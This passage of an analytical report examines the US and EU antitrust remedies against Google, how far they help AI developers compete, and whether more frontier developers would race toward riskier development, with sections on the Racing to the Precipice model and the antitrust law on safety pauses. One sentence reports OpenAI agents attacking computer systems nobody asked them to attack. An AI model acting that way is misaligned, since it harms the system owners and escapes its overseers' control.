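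It is also unlikely that any of these buyers would own Chrome today. Digiday noted in its coverage of the ad tech case that a court would almost certainly suspend a divestiture order during an appeal. A court would probably have suspended an order to sell Chrome too, and the search appeal is still pending.

### Building a browser instead of buying one

Perplexity launched its own browser, Comet, in July 2025, and OpenAI followed in October with ChatGPT Atlas, at first only for Macs. Both browsers include an agent that can carry out tasks on web pages, such as filling a shopping basket. The companies built them on Chromium, so they didn't have to write a browser from scratch.

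An AI developer can therefore give its agent a browser without Chrome, but it lacks Chrome's users, who would have to install a new browser, move their passwords to it and change their habits. Ten months after Atlas launched, Economic Liberties still saw no decline in Google's share of US search.

Google can promote Gemini inside Chrome largely as it likes. People can type "@Gemini" in the address bar to send it a question, and the enforcers complained that Google was making Gemini the main agent in the browser. They asked Mehta to ban this kind of self-preferencing, in which a company uses one of its products to favour another, but he refused.

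His legal reason was that he had never found self-preferencing illegal in this case, so he could not forbid it as a repeat of the offence. He also thought a ban would handicap Google, because its competitors do the same. Meta offers its AI through Instagram and WhatsApp, xAI offers Grok through the social network X, and Perplexity had just launched its browser.

The legal reason is stronger. Perplexity affects hardly anyone when it puts its assistant in a new browser, whereas Chrome has been the most widely used browser in the United States for a decade. Mehta's comparison is fairer in Meta's case, because Meta's apps also have an enormous number of users.

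### Google's investments in AI companies

The enforcers' first proposal, in November 2024, would also have made Google sell its stakes in AI companies that compete with search, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected, telling the court in February 2025 that losing Google's investment would give OpenAI and its partner Microsoft an advantage. In March the enforcers dropped the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences for AI, and asked only for advance notice of new deals.

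Anthropic's argument makes sense, though the company had an obvious interest in keeping its investor happy. Suppose a developer wants to raise $5 billion while its largest shareholder must sell $8 billion of existing shares within six months. Investors who want a stake can wait for the shareholder to cut its price. The developer gets none of the $8 billion and may have to accept a lower price for its new shares, while a competitor whose investor isn't being forced to sell can keep buying chips.

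The opposing concern is that a platform gains influence over its rivals by funding them. Google owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, without voting rights or a board seat. If Google took a customer from Anthropic who was worth $100 in profit to either company, it would earn $100 and lose about $14 through its stake, so it would still have plenty of incentive to compete. An investor with a much larger stake would have less incentive to compete.

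Google probably has more influence over Anthropic as a supplier than as a shareholder. According to Economic Liberties, Anthropic has committed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud services and chips. A company that depends on Google for this much computing power may be less willing to compete with it in search, and Economic Liberties argues that Anthropic has retreated from consumer products to concentrate on businesses. There could be simpler explanations for that shift, such as businesses paying more for AI. Making Google sell its shares in Anthropic, as enforcers originally proposed, would not have reduced Anthropic's need for chips, so it would have addressed the less important part of the relationship.

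Under the notice requirement, Google would have had to tell the enforcers 30 days before completing a deal to invest in, partner with or collaborate with a search competitor, an AI company or a business that controls a way of reaching a search engine. US law already requires notice of large acquisitions, but the minimum size in 2025 was $126.4 million, so Google could have bought a $100 million stake in a company making a new assistant without reporting it under that law.

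Mehta rejected the notice requirement because Google's offence had not involved an acquisition or joint venture. A judge in the Microsoft case had refused a broader version for a similar reason. Mehta's decision probably matters more for partnerships than for small investments. Because Apple controls Safari, Google would probably have had to give notice of the January 2026 agreement to put Gemini models in Siri. The enforcers would have had a month to examine the agreement before it took effect, but they would still have had to go to court to stop it.

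### The ad tech ruling and the Meta case

On 2 September 2026, a year after Mehta's ruling, Judge Brinkema refused to break up Google's advertising technology business. She rejected the sale of AdX, Google's ad exchange, and a possible later sale of most of DFP, its tool for publishers. She also rejected a plan to make the code for DFP's final ad auction open source, Rijo reported.

AdX was more closely connected to Google's offence in this case than Chrome was in the search case, because Brinkema had found that Google illegally tied AdX to DFP. According to Montoya, she nonetheless agreed with Google that courts don't order divestiture for illegal tying. She thought a sale would be too complex and that data sharing and interoperability would achieve the same result. Like Mehta, she thought AI could disrupt the market, though she acknowledged that it had made less progress in ad tech than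 in search.

Brinkema also criticised the enforcers for not having secured a buyer. Montoya objects that interested companies had testified but could not commit to buying AdX before examining it. Large acquisitions normally work this way, so a court that insists on a firm buyer in advance will rarely find one. At trial, Brinkema had also pointed out that an obvious buyer such as Microsoft would face its own antitrust review, Digiday reported. A sale of Chrome would have faced the same difficulty.

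The enforcers' technical evidence may not have helped their case. Google (2025) complained in its brief that the enforcers' software expert had spent only 15 hours reviewing source code and had not looked at the code connecting AdX to DFP. This is Google's description of an opposing witness, but it suggests that a break-up case needs thorough technical preparation.

Even a failed request for divestiture can lead a company to offer more concessions. During the ad tech trial, Google's executives repeatedly promised new concessions on the witness stand, and Google added others afterwards. The Department of Justice credits its trial team for this, though it has an interest in presenting a defeat as a partial victory. The threat of a forced sale probably helped too. The department has not ruled out appealing the court's refusal to order one, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech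 Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

The government's case against Meta failed before it reached the remedy stage. The Federal Trade Commission wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, but in November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that it had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly. A sale of WhatsApp might have mattered a good deal to small AI developers, because an independent WhatsApp would have had no stake in Meta AI when it decided whether to admit rival chatbots.

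Law360 noted that the government still has monopolisation trials ahead against Amazon and Apple. The Apple case matters more for AI assistants because Apple controls what they can do on an iPhone.

### Would a break-up have been worth the risk?

Supporters of divestiture argue that conduct rules leave a monopolist with the means and motive to evade them. In the ad tech case, the enforcers presented evidence that Google had replaced old policies with new ones that also favoured its own products. A separate owner of Chrome would have no reason to favour Google's products unless Google paid it. Vaheesan points out that the Supreme Court has called divestiture the "most effective" antitrust remedy.

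This argument is stronger for assistants than for search. Google would probably have bought back Chrome's search default, but it would have had a harder time making Gemini the only convenient agent in a browser it didn't own. A new owner could have sold the search default to Google and still let people choose Claude or ChatGPT to fill in their forms.

One argument against forcing Google to sell Chrome is that a botched separation would have harmed the browser's users and been hard for a court to reverse. Melamed thinks Mehta was right not to order a sale. A sale would also have weakened Google in AI just when Gemini was far behind ChatGPT, and it would not have helped a developer whose main problem was a shortage of chips or a weak model.

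On the evidence Mehta had in 2025, the case against a sale looks stronger. Of the two likely buyers, one already led the chatbot market and the other planned to keep Google as the default search engine. An independent owner would have been tempted to sell the default position back to Google. The U.S. Department of Justice has dropped its demand for a sale on appeal, but Economic Liberties still wants the court to order one.

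Mehta refused both the sale of Chrome and every limit on self-preferencing, and the result is harder to defend. Google kept Chrome and remained free to give Gemini the best place in it. A duty to give rival agents the same access to Chrome as Gemini, similar to what the EU's decision requires for Android, would have addressed much of the worry about AI without the risks of a sale. Mehta would probably have refused that too, since he thought he had no legal basis for regulating how Google treats AI products inside its own browser.

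## How much do these remedies change who can compete at the frontier?

The remedies could help an AI company win users for its assistant, but they do little to help it train one of the most capable models. Competition for users and competition on model quality overlap less than one might expect. In early 2025 ChatGPT had most US chatbot users, yet no company kept a lead in model quality for long. Anthropic's chatbot had about 3% of that market at the end of 2024, but Anthropic now reports more revenue than OpenAI.

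A remedy aimed at assistants could still affect training. If Google's data improved a rival's answers, or a fairer contract got the rival a place on phones, more people would use its assistant. They would bring in money, and their conversations would show the developer where its models fail. The developer could then buy more computing power and train a better model. Each step probably passes on only part of the gain from the one before, so a real improvement in search can lead to only a tiny change in a training budget.

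### How much does search data improve results?

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) examined whether Google's results were better because of its algorithm or its records of past searches. In April 2020 Cliqz sorted a week of German users' queries into five groups by popularity, and the researchers drew 1,000 queries from each.

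Cliqz then answered every query with 12 different amounts of click data, from its full records down to 0.1% of them, without changing its algorithm or index. More than 560 people rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale. They also rated results from Google and Bing, without knowing which search engine had produced which list.

For the more popular queries, ratings of Cliqz's results stopped rising once it used about 20% of its data, and the results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, Cliqz did much worse than Google, and its results were still improving when it used all its data. People typed each rare query only about once a week, but together these queries made up 74% of the traffic.

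The first clicks on a query improve search results much more than later ones. Suppose two pages could answer a query and 60% of people would prefer the first. A search engine that simply counts clicks will put the better page on top 60% of the time after one click, 68% after five, about 85% after 25 and about 98% after 101. Ten thousand more clicks can add only two points. If a small search engine receives the query once a week, it needs two years to collect 101 clicks, while one with a hundred times as many users needs about a week.

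The experiment may exaggerate the effect of having less data on rare queries. To simulate a smaller dataset, Klein and colleagues multiplied each page's click count by a fraction and rounded down, so a page with a single click lost it even when the simulation kept 90% of Cliqz's data. A search engine with half as many users would still have about half of those single clicks. But they also kept the algorithm's settings fixed, and they expect a search engine with less data to have a worse algorithm too.

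They also couldn't test whether more data would have let Cliqz catch up with Google. They call data sharing necessary for competition in search, but probably not sufficient. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

Studies of larger search engines find smaller effects. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues) used browser records of hundreds of billions of searches on two major search engines to follow about 18,000 fairly new queries that became moderately popular within a year. The click-through rate, the paper's measure of whether people found what they wanted, rose by about 2 percentage points over a query's first 1,000 clicks.

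A difference of 2 or 3 percentage points could matter more than it sounds. If, hypothetically, established search engines reach 70% on rare queries and a newcomer can reach 60% without much data, it would be 20–30% of the gap. However, nearly all the researchers worked at Microsoft, which has told regulators that a lack of data keeps new search engines out.

The same study found that many rare queries express the same need in different words. When the researchers grouped 1.1 billion of them by what people seemed to want, they found about a tenth as many distinct needs. A search engine can therefore use clicks on a common query to answer an oddly worded version of it, and more data makes such links easier to find. Language models can now make some of these links from the meaning of the words alone, so click data may be less useful to an AI developer than it was to Cliqz in 2020.

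### What shared data leaves out

A search engine also learns from each person's past searches, and the remedies share very little of this data. In *Data Network Effects*, an early draft of their study, Schaefer and Sapi (2019) examined about 80 million Yahoo searches from July 2010. They counted a search as successful if the person's last click was on the top result.

Among queries that started with a success rate of 25% and went on to receive 10,000 searches, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points when the people searching had long histories with Yahoo, but only about 4.8 points when their histories were short. A later version of the paper, *Learning from Data and Network Effects* (2020), concludes that a search engine with longer user histories may improve faster than an equally efficient rival with just as many users.

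The study was not an experiment, and people with long histories may simply search for different things. But if the finding is right, Google will keep part of its advantage after it shares its data, because the EU's privacy rules split up each person's history in the shared data. OpenAI has a better chance of making up for this than a search engine that promises not to track people, because a chatbot maker can collect its own histories from users who sign in.

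Chiou and Tucker, in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, found little evidence that search results became less accurate when search engines kept their records for less time. This is consistent with the Cliqz result, because a large search engine that deletes old records still has plenty of recent ones. The finding suggests that fresh data is worth more than a long archive, so the EU's daily deliveries may help rivals more than the two or so deliveries that the US judgment guarantees.

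Using the leader's results, as the US syndication remedy allows, has a different drawback. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) describes an experiment with a Chinese technology company whose search box drew some of its suggestions from the country's leading search engine. For 108 days, the company withheld the leader's suggestions from some of the experiment's 2.3 million participants.

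Clicks on suggestions fell by 8–9% in the first three weeks but by only about 4% in the last few weeks, because the company was learning from its own users instead. The average fall was 4.6%. Based on the researchers' estimate of how suggestions affect later clicks, that would reduce clicks on the top search result by less than 1%. Suggestions are a small part of search, so losing Google's full results would presumably hurt more. Still, the experiment supports Judge Mehta's decision to lower the cap on syndicated queries over time, since a rival that relies on Google for too long may learn more slowly.

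### Do better results bring in more users?

Small improvements in quality seem to lead few people to switch search engines. In Allcott and colleagues' model, sharing Google's click data with Bing left market shares unchanged. Klein and colleagues point to Microsoft's much larger investment in quality when it built ChatGPT's technology into Bing in February 2023. Worldwide search shares barely moved over the next year and a half.

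ChatGPT won an enormous audience without being anyone's default, perhaps because it did something new. Adding a chatbot to Bing did not win it a similar audience, and this may have been because Bing still looked like a search engine that most people had already decided against. An assistant that answers obscure questions slightly better is closer to the Bing case.

Placement has a stronger effect than quality, at least when it gets people to try a product. Rinehart (2025), in *Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements*, doubts this, arguing that Europe's choice screens would have changed the market much more if exclusive deals were the main source of Google's dominance. But a choice screen doesn't get people to try a rival before choosing, which is what changed minds in the Bing experiment.

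For assistants, the EU's Android decision looks more promising than data sharing because it lets a rival do things that users will notice at once, such as answering from across the room or booking a taxi.

### Could new users pay for frontier training?

Even a remedy that brought in many users would add little to what the leading developers already have. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives the following figures.

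| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | About $10 billion | About $17 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | About 47% |
| Valuation sought in November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

The two companies have counted revenue differently in the past, so the real gap may be smaller. Even so, Anthropic's revenue is strong evidence that a developer can pay for frontier models without a huge consumer audience. It earned the money largely from businesses, which don't choose a supplier based on which assistant is the default on a phone.

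OpenAI's revenue also gives a rough idea of what a consumer is worth. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and ChatGPT had about 1 billion monthly users in August. That is about $50 per user per year, which overstates consumer revenue because it includes what businesses pay.

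Suppose the EU's orders on data and Android were very successful, and together gave ChatGPT an eighth more users in Europe, or about 20 million people. At $50 each, the new users would bring in $1 billion a year. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion. A year of this extra revenue would cover about eight days of losses at that rate.

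Spending commitments are larger still. Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a summary of the prospectus the company published before its planned stock market listing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a headline figure of $441 billion, presumably because Tully counts fewer of the company's obligations. Both figures include computing power for serving customers as well as for training, but $1 billion a year is still small by comparison.

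The remedies could also save developers money on search. At Microsoft's list price, a web search for every question ChatGPT received in early 2025 would have cost about $3 billion a year, though OpenAI must have paid far less. If Google's data and results had eliminated that $3 billion cost for five years, the savings would have been $15 billion, or about 2% of Anthropic's commitments.

Developers can also pay for training with money from investors. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand. Investors pay for expected growth, so a better position on phones might be worth more to them than a year's revenue suggests. The benefit to the developer is still modest. If 2% more users raised OpenAI's valuation by 2%, OpenAI would have to sell 0.86% of the company instead of 0.88% to raise $11 billion, the size of the first part of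 its current funding round.

Small sums could still matter for two reasons. First, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay for its computing power while its customers can leave at any time. If demand slowed, a developer with fixed bills would miss even a modest source of income. Second, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan as depending on using AI to speed up its own AI research. If that makes early leads grow, a little more computing power now could matter more than its price implies.

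### Does feedback from users improve the models?

A developer also learns from how people use its assistant, for example when they rephrase a question after a bad answer or abandon a task halfway. By early 2025 this usage data had not determined which developers made the best models, since DeepSeek and xAI had reached the top ten with far fewer users than ChatGPT.

Feedback could become more important as assistants start to carry out tasks for people. A developer whose assistant books taxis on millions of Android phones can see which steps fail, and could use that data to train a better agent if its users and privacy law allow it. This may be the most plausible way for a distribution remedy to affect competition at the frontier. It is still a guess, since rivals won't have the necessary access to Android until 2027, and developers can already train agents in simulated apps or learn from business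 customers.

Google's search records show what people clicked on, so they are a poor substitute for feedback on whether a computer program worked or a proof was correct.

### The remedy that might have changed Google's budget

A ban on default payments could have changed the budget of one frontier developer, Google, much more than data sharing could. If Google's partners had kept it as the default after a ban, it would have saved those payments, which came to more than $26 billion in 2021. That is a fifth of the money Anthropic had on hand, and Google could have spent it on chips for Gemini.

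If the partners had switched to other search engines, Google would have lost advertising revenue instead. The ban could therefore have left Google with either more money to train models or less, depending on what Apple and Samsung chose. This makes it hard to rely on a search remedy to restrain Google in AI.

### Who gains and who loses?

| Group | In the contest for assistant users | In the contest to train frontier models |
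|---|---|---|
| Developers with popular assistants, such as OpenAI | Clear gain, mostly from Android in Europe | Small gain |
| Developers that sell mainly to businesses, such as Anthropic | Modest gain | Almost none |
| Small search firms, such as DuckDuckGo and Brave | Large gain for some, if they can afford to qualify | None, since they are not in it |
| Makers of open-weight models | Small and mostly indirect gain | Almost none |
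| Google | Moderate loss | Little or no loss |

Remedies that open up search results and Android could help Anthropic ground the answers it sells to businesses and would make Claude work better on Android phones. But Anthropic's largest recent gains came from outside these two areas, and a company that buys an AI model to write software has little reason to care about either remedy.

Small search firms have the most to gain relative to their size because more data still improves their results quickly, but they don't all gain equally. DuckDuckGo could get a supplier other than Microsoft, while Brave, which sells results from its own index, would have to compete with Google for customers.

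An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Its maker often has no search product and never sees what people ask the model, so it may not qualify for Google's data. A company that builds a search assistant on the model could qualify instead. The Android decision helps open-weight models more, because it gives small models that run on the phone the same access to the hardware as Google's own. An app maker could use a free open-weight model to compete with Gemini Nano without training a model itself.

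Google loses some of its exclusive access to users and data, but it keeps Chrome, its right to pay for defaults and the profits from search. It also earns money when some of its rivals grow. Anthropic has committed $200 billion to Google's cloud services and chips, about a quarter of the total that Mowshowitz reports, so if a remedy helped Anthropic sell more, part of the proceeds would go to Google.

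### Do the strongest companies gain the most?

Critics can fairly object that data sharing helps companies that hardly need help. OpenAI's investors value it at more than a trillion dollars, so it can easily afford the audits and set-up costs that burden a small company.

Studies of search data find that an extra record is worth most to whoever has the least data. Microsoft would gain little because it already has a large search engine. Cliqz, a small search engine that closed before it could receive any of the data, would probably have gained much more. Small companies therefore have the most to gain from the data but are less able to afford the fees and audits required to get it. Lower fixed fees and lighter audits for small recipients would make access easier, though weaker security would put people's searches at greater risk.

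Whether a remedy succeeds also depends on the market in which it is judged. The US case is about Google's monopoly in search, and a strong challenger is more likely to threaten that monopoly than a weak one. If OpenAI uses the data to take searches from Google, the remedy has worked, however rich OpenAI is. The same result looks less attractive in the market for assistants, because a remedy that improved ChatGPT while leaving Gemini in Chrome could push the two leaders further ahead of everyone else.

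It would be even harder for a remedy to turn a small company into a frontier developer. Perplexity was worth $9 billion at the end of 2024, less than OpenAI raised in the first part of its latest round. Google's data and a button on a popular phone could make Perplexity's product much better and more widely used, but the company would probably still buy or adapt models that someone else had trained.

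### What has changed since the judgment?

The market has changed a great deal since the US judgment took effect in February 2026, but it is hard to attribute any of that change to the judgment. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. The Straits Times attributes the company's recent momentum to new models, price cuts and agents that automate work. OpenAI's growth then seems to have stalled, since its annualised revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier.

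Gemini's rapid growth is only weak evidence that the remedies aren't holding Google back, because the growth figures start in December 2024, more than a year before the judgment took effect. Google's steady share of US search doesn't prove that the remedies have failed, since rivals may not have received any data yet and the first one-year contracts are still running.

Google has changed the terms of its contracts as a direct result of the order. Nobody outside the companies knows whether any phone maker has used its new freedom to choose a different assistant. OpenAI's search index is not an effect of the order, because the company began building it before the judgment.

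Better tests will be possible from 2027. If data sharing works, the companies that receive the data should improve on rare queries well before common ones, and companies that don't receive it should not show the same pattern. The Android decision will be easier to judge because it applies only in the EU and only to Android. If ChatGPT and Claude start growing faster on European Android phones than on European iPhones or American Android phones, the decision is probably the reason.

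## Would more competing developers take greater risks?

Stronger competition could make AI development more dangerous if it pushes companies to take fewer precautions. A developer that spends two extra months testing a model gives its rivals two months to get ahead. If its managers expect those rivals to test less, they have a reason to test less too.

Each additional developer is also another organisation that could make a serious mistake. Suppose each has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year (an invented figure), independently of the others. Three developers would have about a 6% chance of causing at least one, and six would have about an 11% chance. The real risk would probably rise more slowly, because developers can learn from each other's accidents, but more than one company has already had them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,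 describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He adds that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The least careful developer may matter more than the average one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. The people behind several of these programmes dismissed safety concerns. Given the cost of training, most of the 72 can't have been near the frontier, but the paper warns that someone willing to ignore safety might be the first to build artificial general intelligence.

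A larger group of developers also finds it harder to agree on safety rules. Three developers form three pairs that have to trust each other, while six form 15. Racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for each developer to check what the others are doing.

### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. The model has five quantities:

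- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another team.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, *c* − *s*, so taking precautions lowers its score. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster, because the race ends once the AI is built.

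Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Losing to a rival is therefore as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1, while a team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and µ and *e* both equal 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team cut its level to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.5 to it, so it would gain about 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut would add a percentage point to the risk of disaster, lowering its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team wants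 to change.

With five teams at the same safety level of 0.5, the same small cut still gains a team 0.005 but loses it only 0.002, because each team would win only a fifth of the time. Every team therefore keeps cutting until its safety level reaches 0.2, where the chance of disaster is 80%. Adding teams makes each one more reckless because each is less likely to win, and a team's own precautions matter only if it wins.

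The safety level in this version is µ/(*en*), capped at 1, so greater hostility (*e*) has the same effect on safety as a larger number of teams (*n*). If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and five teams choose 0.4.

What the teams know also matters. The table shows the chance of disaster from the model's formulas when µ is 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
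|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak will drop precautions to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. If the leader's capability is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.6, with *e* at 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up could overtake it by taking fewer precautions.

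More teams can make the race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With µ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend above all on the assumption that the first AI ends the race and that the losers' payoff then depends only on how they feel about the winner. The market so far has not worked that way. OpenAI now earns less than Anthropic but still takes in billions of dollars a quarter, so coming second pays very well, which would mean a lower *e* in the model.

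The assumption could become more realistic if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. A small lead might then become impossible to close, and developers would have much more to lose by coming second. Amodei thinks such work by AI systems has already sped up progress sharply since about the summer of 2026.

The model also assumes that carelessness hurts a team only if the team wins and disaster follows. It leaves out the possibility that customers leave, regulators intervene or smaller accidents give a warning. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) relaxes this assumption by having the race run over many rounds. Careless developers move faster and take a larger share of the market, but they may be found out and earn nothing.

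Suppose, hypothetically, that two developers share a market worth 100 and precautions cost each of them 2. If both are careful, each earns 48. If one ignores safety and moves one and a half times as fast, it earns 60, or nothing if it is found out. Leaving aside any prize for finishing first, ignoring safety is more profitable only if the chance of being found out is below 20%. More competitors might therefore improve safety if customers could switch to another developer after a scandal and outsiders could spot careless work in time.

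*To regulate or not* (2019), which uses a similar model, also examines when unsafe development harms society. In its basic version, the unsafe developer itself bears the risk of disaster. This assumption fits a product failure that ruins its maker, but not a cyberattack or a pandemic that hurts people who never used the product.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the original model a promise by developers to share enormous profits. Developers have less reason to take risks if they will get part of the winnings even when they lose. With two teams, public capabilities and µ at 1, cutting *e* from 1 to 0.5 raises each team's expected payoff from about 0.17 to 0.44, so the teams should want a less hostile race.

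In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute that the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. They argue that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If one side's restraint encourages the other's, slowing down can be in a developer's own interest.

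Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people respond this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Unlike people playing a game, executives have lawyers and shareholders to consider, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

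### Has rivalry weakened safety in practice?

The best evidence that developers feel this pressure comes from their own staff, who see the decisions from inside. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The letter doesn't show which tests a company skipped or shortened because of a rival.

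OpenAI shows more specific signs. In April 2025, people familiar with its testing told the Financial Times that some testers now had days to evaluate a new model, down from months. OpenAI attributed this to more efficient and partly automated tests, which is possible, since shorter tests are not always worse. That month the company also revised its safety policy to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The policy set conditions for any such adjustment, but it made OpenAI's precautions depend partly on those of its least careful serious competitor.

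In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months, and none did. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei argues instead that models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so a pause would have achieved little. His company had an interest in continuing, but the argument is reasonable, and it makes the letter's failure weaker evidence of a race to the bottom.

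Anthropic's recent conduct supports both answers, because it was willing to slow down alone, but by much less than it would like all developers to slow down together. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

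Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors didn't penalize the company for the delay, but one morning's share price is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in adopting it. He calls this a "race to the top". This is plausible because a few hundred researchers can be worth more to a developer than millions of users, but Amodei, as Anthropic's CEO, has an obvious interest in making the argument.

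A better test is whether other developers have adopted a burdensome practice. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that later that month six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's. The accord is voluntary, and government pressure may explain it better than competition does, but developers' commitments have clearly not all moved in the same direction.

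Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. This makes its restraint weaker evidence of how other developers would behave. In the race model, too, a developer with a comfortable lead can take some safety precautions and stay ahead.

Rivalry seems to limit the precautions developers take on their own, but not to prevent them entirely. It is much less clear that this effect depends on the number of developers. All this evidence comes from a field that already had several strong competitors, so it can't show whether three would be more cautious than six.

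### What does antitrust law say about safety agreements?

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, share technology or agree on common aims. Antitrust law makes all of these harder for large competitors. A merger between two leading developers would face a long review. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, even if none of the companies has a monopoly.

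Researchers have proposed that AI companies cooperate to avoid a harmful race, but competition law exists to keep companies competing. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined 14 forms of such cooperation under EU law and concluded that several could break Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

In the United States, the legality of an agreement between competitors depends largely on how a court classifies it. Courts judge most such agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against the harm. But courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, meaning that the companies don't get to justify them. Developers that promised each other not to train or release new models would be limiting output, whatever their motive.

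Felstead applies this to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control.

| How developers pause | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
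| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Higher, because one company's failed test stops another company's work |
| All sign an agreement to pause together | Highest, because a court could find it illegal *per se* |
| A law requires all of them to stop | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

To make a pause work, developers would want firm promises, inspections and penalties for cheating, but these also make it legally dangerous because each helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

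Safety might not count as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, an association of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act and would not let an industry defend itself by claiming that competition was too dangerous.

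AI developers could try to argue that their situation is different. The engineers' ban directly protected their fees, and customers who hired a cheap engineer chose to do so, whereas an AI disaster could harm people who had no dealings with the developer. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by test results. But a company's lawyers must consider the risk of years of litigation, class actions and triple damages, so they could reasonably advise against a pause even if it would eventually have survived in court.

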